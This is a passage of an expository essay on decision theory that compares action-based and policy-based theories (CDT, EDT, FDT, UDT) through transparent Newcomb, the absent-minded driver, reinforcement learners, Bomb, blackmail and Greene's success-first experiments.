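An agent who would pass up the visible $1,000 if the other box were empty gets $1,001,000. Under the empty rule, the predictor fills that box because she would do this, so she sees the million, takes both boxes, and never has to pass up the $1,000.

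At a decision point, in the causal sense of "could", an agent who sees the million could get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If she sees an empty box, she could get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking one. Taking both boxes is therefore point-optimal at each observation, under every rule. But an agent who always takes both earns $1,000 under every rule, while the policy-optimal agent earns $1,000,000 under the full and strict rules and $1,001,000 under the empty rule.

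EDT doesn't help, although it recommends one box when the second box is opaque. Once the agent has seen what is in the box, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so EDT also recommends taking both. (With a perfect predictor and the full rule, an agent who sees the million is certain to take one box, so the EDT value of taking both is 0/0. A small chance of error removes this problem.)

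The gap remains large when the predictor is fallible. MacDermott and his co-authors calculate that with a 99 per cent accurate predictor and the full rule, followers of CDT and EDT average $11,000. An agent who takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty averages $990,010. Followers of either theory would accept a binding commitment to this policy if offered one before the forecast.

As Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writers on decision theory often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Here the ranking depends on whether we measure an action's value after the agent has seen the box or a policy's average payoff before she sees it.

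### Policies that survive every single change

Point-optimality can also fail to single out one policy. Suppose two exact copies of an agent each choose A or B. Each copy gets 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If both follow the policy "always A", a copy who switched to B in the causal sense would get nothing, because the other's choice is held fixed at A. A is therefore point-optimal for both. But B is point-optimal under "always B" for the same reason, since a copy who switched to A would get nothing instead of 2. Both policies therefore pass the test, although "always B" gives each copy twice as much.

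It also accepts a third policy. Let x be the probability with which each copy chooses A, using independent randomisation. For either copy,

Value of A = x

Value of B = 2(1 − x)

The two actions have equal expected payoffs when x is 2/3, so a copy who expects the other to randomise in that way has no reason to prefer either action. The average payoff, x² + 2(1 − x)², is then 2/3, which is its minimum. A policy can therefore pass the test at every decision point and still be the worst available.

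In the logical sense of "could", if a copy supposes that her decision procedure returns B, she also supposes that both copies choose B. She compares 1 with 2 and chooses B.

However, an agent using the logical sense can also get stuck if she varies only one answer at a time. Suppose an agent facing the strict rule would take both boxes whatever she sees, and so earns $1,000. If her procedure returned "one box" only for a full box, the predictor would still leave the box empty and she would still earn $1,000. If it returned "one box" only for an empty box, she would earn nothing. She has to change both answers together to get the million.

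This matters for FDT because in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula the agent sets only the output for her actual observation. She can still find the better policy if she supposes that changing one output changes the other, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. An agent who compares whole policies doesn't need that assumption.

### When the best policy also passes the test

We can also ask whether each action in a policy-optimal policy is point-optimal. In the transparent problem, we assumed the agent was certain she was looking at a real box. Under that assumption, the answer seemed to be no, since the best policy under the full rule has her take one box while looking at the million.

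If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent, she may be the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with Newcomb's original problem and an agent who gives this possibility a probability of one half. If she is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. If she is outside it, taking one box costs her $1,000. Under CDT, one box is therefore better by

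0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

To extend this to other problems, we need a rule for *self-locating* beliefs, which are beliefs about which of several indistinguishable situations one is in. Under *generalised thirding*, the probability of being in a situation is proportional to the number of times an agent with her policy can expect to be in it. Suppose the predictor simulates her only if a fair coin lands tails, and otherwise fills the box at random. She makes one real choice and, on average, half a simulated one, so her probability of being simulated is one third. Taking one box is then better by about $332,667 in expectation.

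Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the general result in 1997. It covers agents who remember nothing of their earlier choices, in problems where anything that depends on their policy does so only through exact copies of them. In such problems, every policy-optimal policy is also point-optimal under CDT with generalised thirding.

To see why, suppose the agent has a policy and considers shifting a small probability ε from action a to action b after some observation. For each situation s in which she would make that observation, let N(s) be the number of times she can expect to be in s. Let Q(s, a) be her expected payoff if she does a this once in s and follows her policy on every other occasion. To a first approximation, the shift changes her expected payoff by

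ε × Σ N(s) × (Q(s, b) − Q(s, a))

Her self-locating probability for each s is N(s) divided by the total of all the N(s). So the sum equals that total multiplied by the amount by which b's expected utility under CDT exceeds a's. If b had a higher expected utility under CDT than an action a that the policy sometimes takes, shifting a little probability from a to b would raise the expected payoff, so the policy would not be optimal.

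Piccione and Rubinstein's own example is the absent-minded driver. She is on a highway with two exits that look the same to her, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second takes her home and pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her expected payoff is

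4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and it is then 4/3.

We can check the theorem on this policy. She is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so generalised thirding gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. If she continues at the first exit and then follows her policy, she expects 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. If she continues at the second, she gets 1. So

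Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Since the two actions are equally good, she has no reason to abandon her policy. (The figure is 8/5 instead of 4/3 because her beliefs count a drive that reaches both exits twice.)

The driver's preferred action depends on her self-locating beliefs. Suppose she gives each possible drive its ordinary probability and divides it equally between the exits she reaches on that drive. The probability that she is at the first exit is then 2/3, and continuing has an expected value of 5/3, compared with 4/3 for exiting. She would therefore want to continue for certain, but doing so at both exits earns only 1.

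The theorem also explains the transparent-box case. Suppose the predictor applies the full rule by simulating the agent in front of a full box, and her policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. When she sees the million, she is equally likely to be inside or outside the simulation. Inside, taking one box gets her $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Outside, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,000 on average, so the policy-optimal action is also point-optimal. Taking both boxes was point-optimal only for an agent who was certain she was not being simulated.

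### Why the converse fails

Being point-optimal doesn't make a policy policy-optimal, because the test covers only small changes, or changes on one occasion. The driver's case shows this if we change her payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. She should always continue, which gets her 2. Suppose, though, that her policy is always to exit. She is then certain that she is at the first exit. If she continued just this once, she would follow her policy at the next exit and get nothing, so she exits and gets 1.

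With the original payoffs, the same reasoning makes "always exit" unstable. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains, a CDT driver with that policy thinks that if she continued once, she would take the second exit and get home. In both versions, she assumes she will follow her policy at her next choice, even as she considers departing from it now. This assumption leads her away from a bad policy under the original payoffs but keeps her in a bad one under the changed payoffs.

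For a similar reason, the strict rule permits always taking both boxes, even if the agent thinks she may be in a simulation. Changing her answer to only one of the two observations can't get the box filled.

Cooper and colleagues describe a more elaborate case, a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player tends to choose as the agent does but is less decisive. She also chooses twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Three policies pass the test: always defecting, cooperating with probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with probability of about 0.88. The last is policy-optimal, while cooperating with probability 0.36 gives the lowest expected payoff of all.

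A policy that passes may therefore still not be the best one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the policies that pass are exactly the points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard set of equations and inequalities for a constrained maximum. Every maximum in these problems satisfies them, but other points can too. The paper also proves that finding the best of the policies that pass is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

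The direction of the theorem that holds also has limits. Cooper and colleagues extend it to predictors and other agents that are not exact copies, as long as their behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. They adjust the probability the agent gives to being each of them. If their behaviour changes in sudden jumps, then in some problems no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the optimal policy pass. Nozick's rule about random choices creates such a jump, because the predictor leaves the box empty if there is any chance that the agent will randomise.

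One may also doubt the beliefs themselves. If the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, she has some reason to think she is in it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the forecast even without a simulation, on the grounds that anything certain to act as she does should count as a copy. A causal decision theorist can reply that a number in the predictor's notebook doesn't make a choice, and that these beliefs were chosen because they give the answer a one-boxer wants.

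### Learning from single actions

The same gap between actions and policies appears when an agent learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly chooses each day between a careful style and a more aggressive one. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful days go better. The manufacturer then makes every car careful. Other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of the cars, and journeys take much longer than expected from the trial. The trial measured the effects of single actions under a fixed policy, but other drivers respond to the policy.

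Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is optimal given that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually takes the action with the highest estimate almost all the time. If another action were better under that policy, the learner would eventually estimate a higher reward for that action and move away from the policy.

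Their version of Newcomb's problem puts 5 in the visible box, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability x, the learner's current probability of taking one box. The average rewards are

One box: 10x

Both boxes: 10x + 5

Policy x: 10x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But a learner that does this and occasionally tries both boxes finds that taking both earns 15, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often. This lowers the rewards of both actions equally, so taking both still earns 5 more. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5.

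A learner that explores too little can avoid this. If it always takes one box and stops trying both, its estimate of the value of taking both may stay too low, and it keeps earning 10. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner has to meet only a weaker condition, that the actions it takes are equally good given its policy. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, whether or not the policy is good.

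The condition also doesn't guarantee that the learner settles on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that takes the action that looks best, except in rare experiments, never chooses with equal probabilities, so it can't settle on this policy, and it can't settle on any other either.

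In the game with A and B, all three policies from earlier are ratifiable, so we can't tell from the theorem which one a learner will reach. Bell and colleagues use this game with A and B swapped.

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem is consistent with the result for Newcomb's problem, where the best policy isn't ratifiable, because the policy affects the reward differently in the two cases. In the theorem, the predictor's simulation is one of the situations the agent might be in, so, given her self-locating beliefs, she gives weight to what her action does there. In Bell and colleagues' version, the learner acts only in front of the real boxes, and their contents depend directly on its policy, so it never credits an action for its effect on the prediction.

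### Two separate questions

Critics think the transparent boxes and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy both count against CDT, but for different reasons. MacDermott and his co-authors distinguish the two cases by adding nodes for *mechanisms* to a causal graph. Each ordinary variable, such as the agent's action, gets an extra node that fixes how it responds to the variables that influence it. The mechanism behind her action is her policy. In Newcomb's problem, two paths run from her policy to the payoff, one through her action and one through the forecast. If the boxes are transparent, there is also an arrow from the forecast to her action, because she sees what the predictor did.

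The forecast stays the same if the agent varies her action and counts only physical effects, but it changes if she varies her policy. When she compares policies, she must also stop conditioning on what she has observed. If she held fixed that the box is full, the policy of taking both boxes would look $1,000 better, just as the action does.

The other question is whether she counts only *physical* dependence or *logical* dependence too. Combining the two questions gives four theories:

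| What the agent varies | Dependence | Opaque Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, seeing the million under the full rule | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| action | physical | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| action | logical | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| policy | physical | one box | one box | defect |
| policy | logical | one box | one box | cooperate |

The top row is ordinary CDT. As far as MacDermott and his co-authors knew, the theory in the second row had not appeared in the literature before. They put FDT in the bottom row, treating it as a choice of whole policy. **Updateless decision theory (UDT)**, the rule of choosing the policy that is best by one's prior beliefs and following it whatever one observes, also belongs there if we give it logical dependence. EDT can also vary either the action or the policy, and in these three problems its answers match those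 of the logical theory that varies the same thing.

CDT recommends taking two boxes in opaque Newcomb, and the other three theories recommend taking one. Taking one box there therefore doesn't show whether an agent chooses policies, counts logical dependence, or does both. The transparent version tests only whether she chooses policies, since agents who do so take one box whichever dependence they count. The dilemma with a copy tests only whether she counts logical dependence. She has no observation for her policy to depend on, so comparing policies instead of actions makes no difference.

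People who accept the same argument for one-boxing can therefore disagree about later cases. If an agent is persuaded that she should choose as she would have committed herself to choose, she has a reason to take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but not yet a reason to cooperate with a copy. If she is persuaded that her procedure gives the same output wherever it runs, she has a reason to cooperate, but may still take both boxes when she can see the million.

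The rows also differ in how the agent could learn the numbers she needs. For CDT, an experimenter could assign actions at random to people like her and record the payoffs, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. For the theory that varies policies physically, the experimenter would assign whole policies and let the predictor examine the people who had them. The logical rows still lack such a method.

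### Policy-based causal decision theory

The third row of the table appeals to anyone who wants to take one box without reasoning from logically impossible suppositions. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops a theory of this kind called policy-based causal decision theory. The theory keeps Pearl's surgery and an ordinary physical graph, but the agent sets the node for her policy instead of the node for her action.

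One objection is that an agent controls what she does now but not what kind of agent she is. Barnett answers that a policy is just a collection of decision problems, each paired with an action, so anyone who can choose the action in each problem can choose the policy. But Barnett concedes that a causal decision theorist may accept this and still deny that the effects of having had a policy are relevant to her decision now.

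A second objection concerns plans that the agent has already failed to carry out. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to her, with a discount of $100 if she filled in a form last year. The best plan was to fill in the form and then join, for a gain of $50. She can't remember whether she did, and gives it a probability of p. Joining now is worth

50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50

She should join only if p is at least one half. If she followed a policy-based theory on which she should play her part in the best overall plan, she would join even when she was almost certain that she had never filled in the form. Barnett replies that the theory, carefully stated, implies the same choice as CDT here. This seems right if her policy for today's problem had no influence on whether she filled in the form last year, because what she did then is a fixed fact, unlike a forecast based on her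 policy.

In the dilemma with a copy, the theory's recommendation depends on where we place the policy in the graph. MacDermott and his co-authors place one policy node in each agent, with the shared source code as their common cause. Setting one node leaves the other unchanged, so the agent defects. Barnett prefers to read the case as stipulating that whatever decision function the agent has, her twin has the same one. If we represent this with a single policy node that influences both agents, she cooperates. Choosing between these graphs is the earlier question of whether to imagine changing her makeup before or after the copying. The two machines on opposite sides of the galaxy have no common physical cause, so a single node for both policies would have to represent something other than a physical cause.

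## Whether actions and policies answer different questions

When an agent sees the million in the transparent box, taking both boxes is the better act by the causal outcome function, but under the best policy she takes only one. These claims conflict only if they answer the same question. Perhaps CDT and EDT are theories of which act is best and UDT is a theory of which policy is best, in which case a two-boxer and a one-boxer could both be right.

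### The reconciling view

MacAskill defends a version of this view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He relies on a distinction from moral philosophy between what makes an act right and the procedure a person should use to decide. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for right acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT by pointing to how much utility its followers obtain, which MacAskill reads as a claim about procedures. So he finds it odd to compare the three as if they were rivals.

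Instead of FDT, he proposes *global* CDT, which applies the causal standard to anything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and sets of rules. On this view, defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but being a cooperative person may still be best if other people can tell what someone is like, or if her past conduct affects whom she gets to deal with. A cooperative act can therefore be irrational even when it comes from the most rational disposition to have.

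Cole Wyeth makes a similar distinction in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory is about finding the best act, assuming the agent is separate from the rest of the world. Policy theory is about finding the best policy when the environment may respond to the policy itself, as Newcomb's predictor does. The sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, explains that agent theory is about finding the best agent to physically build, which also requires considering limits on computation. Wyeth classes CDT as an action theory and FDT as a policy theory. EDT can be either, because there are two ways to extend it to a series of choices. Wyeth concludes that arguing over whether CDT or EDT is better looks silly.

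The division is not entirely neutral, since Wyeth also holds that agent theory should ultimately decide between CDT and EDT. Wyeth's verdict on Newcomb's problem is about a single act. Wyeth would take one box because of a roughly 50 per cent chance of being in the predictor's simulation, but would take both if sure of being outside it.

The reconcilers are right that "this act is best" and "that policy is best" can both be true. But the agent in front of the boxes can perform only one act. If the best policy prescribes a different act from the best one, knowing that both claims are true does not tell her what to do. MacAskill would still tell her to perform the best act, and a follower of UDT would still tell her to do what the best policy prescribes.

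### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill argues for judging single acts mainly through a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that she would take the right one. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases. It left her a note explaining that it had predicted she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

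MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on his post points out that this matters. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the real agent can plan to take the left box if it is empty and the right one if it holds a bomb. The predictor then forecasts "left" and leaves no bomb, and in the one case in 10²⁴ where it errs, she takes the right box and pays $100. FDT therefore has no reason to recommend taking the left box when it holds a bomb. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, which removes the ambiguity.

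In that version, let L be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death.

| On seeing the bomb she would | How often she sees it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| take the right box | almost always | almost exactly $100 |
| take the left box | once in 10²⁴ cases | L ÷ 10²⁴ |

Taking the left box has the smaller expected loss unless L exceeds 10²⁶ dollars. If L is $10 million, the expected loss is a tiny fraction of a cent. FDT therefore recommends the left box, even to an agent who sees the bomb. The recommendation depends on the predictor's extreme accuracy. If L were the same but the predictor made one error in 10,000 predictions, the expected loss from taking the left box would be $1,000, and FDT would recommend paying the $100.

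MacAskill thinks the recommendation is plainly wrong, and explains why with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each action would bring her, she should choose the action with the highest utility, and doesn't need expected utilities to do so. CDT and EDT both satisfy the principle in Bomb, where they recommend the right-hand box. Anyone who doubts that the agent could be completely certain can use a version that requires only near-certainty.

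A defender of FDT can object that "what each action would bring her" already contains a "could". In the causal sense, taking the left box would kill her. In the logical sense, if her procedure returned "left" on seeing a bomb, the predictor would almost certainly have left no bomb. So the principle isn't neutral between the two senses. This makes it weaker as a proof, but it is still a strong reason to doubt FDT, because under FDT she evaluates the left box by what happens in worlds without a bomb, even though she can see a bomb in hers.

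A better reply is that people who follow Guaranteed Payoffs do worse in other cases. Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him on arrival. Once in town she faces no uncertainty, and keeping her money is better for her than paying. If she follows the principle, she won't pay, and the driver can foresee this and will leave her in the desert.

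A betting game shows the cost. A predictor tosses a fair coin and the agent calls it. If she is right, she can demand $2, but the predictor pays only if it expects that she would have paid $1 had she been wrong. An agent who pays when she loses averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 a game. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs averages $0, because she keeps her dollar when she loses and the predictor therefore pays her nothing when she wins.

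MacAskill can accept both results. Global CDT recommends becoming someone who pays, if the agent has the chance before the predictor or the driver examines her, but it still counts the payment itself as a mistake.

Saying that the agent might be the simulation does not settle Bomb either, because taking the left box and taking the right box both pass the test of single changes, as several policies did in the game with A and B. If her policy is to take the right box, the simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb, so she has about an even chance of being either. Taking the left box would save the real agent $100 if she is simulated but kill her if she is real, so she should take the right one. If her policy is to take the left box, real agents like her almost never see a bomb, so if she sees one she is almost certainly simulated. If she took the right box in the simulation, the predictor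 would plant a real bomb, and the real agent, still following the policy of taking the left box, would set it off. So she should take the left one.

This calculation also assumes that a simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. Someone who cares only about her own experiences gains nothing by taking the left box if she is in the simulation, and burns to death if she takes it outside. Many people plausibly have roughly these preferences, but UDT, as its defenders usually state it, does not allow for them.

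### Blackmail

Schwarz makes the same complaint as MacAskill with a less exotic case. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The agent is rationally certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

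Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case with larger sums. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish damaging information, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay. Let e be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from an agent who would refuse. An agent who would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses e × $1,000,000 on average. When e is 0.09 per cent, this average loss is $900, so under FDT the agent refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer made a mistake. If e were above 0.1 per cent, she would pay. By the same reasoning, if we put the ruin in Schwarz's case at $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer errs less than once in a million.

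Schwarz points out that the advantage of refusing in these calculations comes almost entirely from situations in which no letter arrives, so the agent has nothing to refuse. This is odd, because an agent normally evaluates an act by considering situations in which she performs it. Schwarz therefore suggests that FDT should describe what would happen if it recommended refusing, rather than what would happen if she refused. This change makes the theory easier to understand, but it also makes it clearer that the agent is evaluating something other than her act.

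One reader of Schwarz's post defended FDT by saying that the person who receives the letter may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, whose response determines whether the real agent is blackmailed. Schwarz replied that the agent can be sure she is real. If the blackmailer sometimes errs, some real people who would refuse still receive letters, so this defence can't cover every recipient.

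Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to how well followers of FDT do overall, but that depends on what we count. Followers of FDT receive fewer letters, while among people who have received one, followers of CDT do much better. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems without asking how the problems arose. By that measure, selfish followers of CDT generally do better, though Schwarz can't prove that this is the right measure either.

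We can also get the practical benefits of refusing blackmail without changing decision theory. If the agent is proud and would rather be ruined than submit, CDT recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. To design an agent who succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would have her follow CDT and care about other people. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise.

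Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, seems to count against FDT however we measure success. Having a child would make the agent miserable, but she would rather exist miserably than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having one. A follower of CDT in her position doesn't have a child and has a better life.

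Procreation is a problem only for FDT's use of logical dependence, however. The agent's policy had no physical influence on her father, and his choice varies with hers only through logical dependence. If she compares policies but counts only physical dependence, as in policy-based CDT, she also declines to procreate. In Blackmail, by contrast, the blackmailer may have studied the agent herself, in which case comparing policies by their physical effects is enough to favour refusing.

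### Advising an agent and designing one

In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski says UDT is meant to optimise expected utility according to the prior that belongs to the decision problem. Demski thinks every statement of a problem should include a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it. In Bomb, that procedure includes all the cases in which the predictor plants no bomb, and taking the left box is best on average over those cases.

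MacAskill objects that a prior is a bad guide once better evidence arrives. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. She should obviously choose hummus, even though her prior favoured avocado. Demski answers that she should use her prior to judge policies, and a policy can make her choice depend on what she tastes. If her prior gave avocado a 60 per cent chance of being her favourite, always choosing avocado gets her the sandwich she prefers 60 per cent of the time. Choosing whichever she prefers after tasting both gets it every time. In ordinary cases like this, following the best policy leads to the same choice as updating on the evidence. The choices differ when something else in the problem, such as a predictor, responds to what she would have done on other evidence.

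This exchange involves two different jobs for a decision theory. One is to advise someone who is already at a decision point, with certain beliefs and certain actions open to her. The other is to design a decision procedure, which returns an action for any decision point, and see what happens when we place it in a problem. For the designer, a problem is a kind of program that produces a history and a payoff. It can call the procedure at one or more decision points, including hypothetical ones, but it can't read the procedure's code. With transparent boxes, for example, the problem calls the procedure to find out what it would return on seeing the million, fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly, and then calls the procedure again with the box's actual contents.

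Someone who takes the designer's side can reject the reconciling view. They can argue that a decision point is only part of a problem, and that we cannot tell from this part alone whether the procedure we are judging could ever reach that point. The smoking lesion shows why this might matter. Suppose a fifth of people have the lesion and everyone follows CDT. Everyone then smokes, so a fifth of smokers have the lesion, as in the whole population. Telling an agent in this population that smoking is strong evidence of the lesion would be telling her something false about people like her. Yudkowsky and Soares make the corresponding point about EDT, whose followers would all abstain, and recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

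It seems unfair to blame a procedure for acting badly on false information about the problem. A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what happens when we run that procedure in it. There are at least two ways to make this precise:

- **Observation calibration** requires that the agent's beliefs at each decision point be what she would get by updating the true statistics of the problem on what she observes there. The problem may still ask what she would do on seeing a full box when no box is full.
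- **Subjective-state calibration** requires her beliefs to be accurate across all the occasions on which the problem consults her procedure in that state, hypothetical ones included. When a predictor imagines her in front of a full box, she may believe only that the box *appears* full.

Under the full rule with a perfect predictor, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it in reality. Under observation calibration, the predictor can still ask her what she would do with a full box. Under subjective-state calibration, she should be certain that any box that appears full to her is imaginary.

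The choice of condition affects the argument about policies. UDT is optimal in every observation-calibrated problem if it has the right prior. Under the stricter condition, an agent who updates on her evidence can also have what she needs to act well, because her beliefs allow that she may be in a hypothetical consultation. If the predictor simulates her seeing the bomb, she then can't know exactly what each box will do to her, contrary to MacAskill's stipulation. A critic of UDT may reasonably prefer the stricter condition, although it requires a theory of self-locating beliefs. The main argument for the looser condition is that it appears to cover more problems, but it isn't clear that it does.

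Lewis rejected the demand for calibration because he wanted a decision theory that could also advise agents who are somewhat irrational, particularly in what they know about themselves. That is reasonable for an adviser. A designer has less reason to build in mistaken beliefs, but real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and learning may not correct them in time.

Another argument doesn't depend on design. Decisions belong to one agent, rather than several, largely because they serve common purposes. Good advice to an agent should therefore not set her decisions against each other. In the adversarial offer, the buyer's decisions clearly conflict when she pays $0.20 on Monday to prevent her own purchase on Tuesday.

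How much this rules out depends on what counts as conflict. On one proposal, an agent's decisions conflict if some other set of choices would be better from at least one decision point and worse from none. If the loser of the coin game cares only about the world where the coin landed as it did, she can keep her dollar without conflict, because paying would be worse from where she now stands. If she cares about both results, she should pay. So the demand for unity supports policies only for agents whose preferences at different decision points concern the same things.

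UDT also has a drawback, which its defenders concede. CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs, plus causal information for CDT. UDT also needs a prior, and its advice depends on which one is used. In the coin game, suppose her prior had given her call only a 10 per cent chance of being right. The policy of paying would then be worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70, and she should refuse. An agent who has already seen the coin land must therefore know what she ought to have believed beforehand. This is easy enough for a coin, but it is much harder to say which mathematical truths her prior should already include. No single version of UDT is optimal in every calibrated problem.

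### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes a different defence of policies, from Nate Soares. He claims that all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions. In his view, people write a program to compare actions and return the best one so that returning a worse one would contradict its code. When such a program takes $10 instead of $5, the history in which it takes $5 is inconsistent with how the program works.

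Soares applies this to observations too. Under the empty rule, a perfect predictor fills the box for anyone who would take one box on seeing it empty, so it is inconsistent for such an agent to see an empty box. An adviser who tells this agent "suppose you see an empty box" is describing a situation that agents of this kind do not get into. Demski cites Soares's argument against MacAskill, and thinks it can count in a theory's favour that its followers can't be put into a bad scenario.

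Making a scenario inconsistent is an advantage only if something better replaces it. Under the full rule, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million makes it inconsistent for her to see the million, and she ends up with less money as a result. We therefore still have to compare what happens to agents with each procedure, and the inconsistency adds little to that comparison.

The argument is also weaker when predictors are fallible. In Bomb, a willingness to take the left box makes the bad history extremely improbable but still possible. The commenter who quotes Soares also objected that most of Schwarz's cases were impossible, and Schwarz replied that he meant them all to include some chance of error. An agent holding a blackmail letter or looking at a bomb can't make that history inconsistent by acting in it. She can say that histories like hers are rare among agents who would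 refuse, but this is again a comparison of averages.

### Greene's experiments

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a researcher testing a drug. We imagine a world in which everything the agent believes about her situation is accurate, then work out how well agents do on average as we vary one thing, which Greene calls the independent variable. Greene argues that people disagree over Newcomb's problem because they choose different independent variables.

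| What the experiment varies | Opaque Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the act, controlling for everything it does not cause | both boxes | both boxes | smoke |
| the act, letting the prediction vary with it | one box | both boxes | disputed |
| the agent's decision theory | one box | one box | smoke |

The last row uses causal reasoning throughout. Adopting a theory that recommends one box causes the predictor to expect one box, but adopting a theory that recommends abstaining doesn't affect the lesion. Greene's experiments therefore give both verdicts that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted from FDT, without the agent having to suppose anything logically impossible.

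Greene thinks we should vary the theory. If agents have the same goals, and we remove differences in their abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd if being rational made them do worse, so the agents who do best should be the most rational. A two-boxer will deny that this removes differences in luck, since one agent finds a full box and another an empty one. Choosing an experiment doesn't resolve this disagreement, which is the old dispute over "Why ain'cha rich?". Greene's approach does show the reconcilers' view at its strongest, because each experiment is well defined and measures something real. But it doesn't establish which experiment an agent should rely on when she has to act.

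Greene starts the experiment when an agent can first adopt a decision theory, so that it captures all the effects of adopting one. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her theory cannot have influenced the forecast. We would then be testing whatever produced her, which Greene calls an agent generator. Greene does not count this as a test of her rationality.

This limit matters in Bomb, where the predictor is long dead. Suppose the predictor examined the agent when she was a young adult and died soon afterwards. Agents whose theory recommends the left box then nearly always find no bomb and save $100, so Greene's experiment supports the left box. But if the predictor somehow worked out what she would do and died before she was born, changing her theory doesn't affect the bomb, and the experiment supports the right box. FDT recommends the left box in both cases. Judging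 theories instead of acts therefore can't support FDT's verdict in every version of Bomb unless it is combined with logical dependence.

Greene finds a related difficulty in Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which an agent follows the strategy she would have chosen for herself using her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. If she counts only causal effects, she has to know how likely it is, by those beliefs, that the prediction still lies in the future. Let t be that probability. With an almost perfect predictor, binding herself to one box gains $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 if it isn't. One box is better when

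999,000t > 1,000(1 − t)

or when t exceeds 0.001. It is hard to see what t should be for someone with no evidence about anything, and the agent standing in front of the boxes may wonder why her choice should depend on it. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the difficulty, because it does not depend on where in time the agent is.

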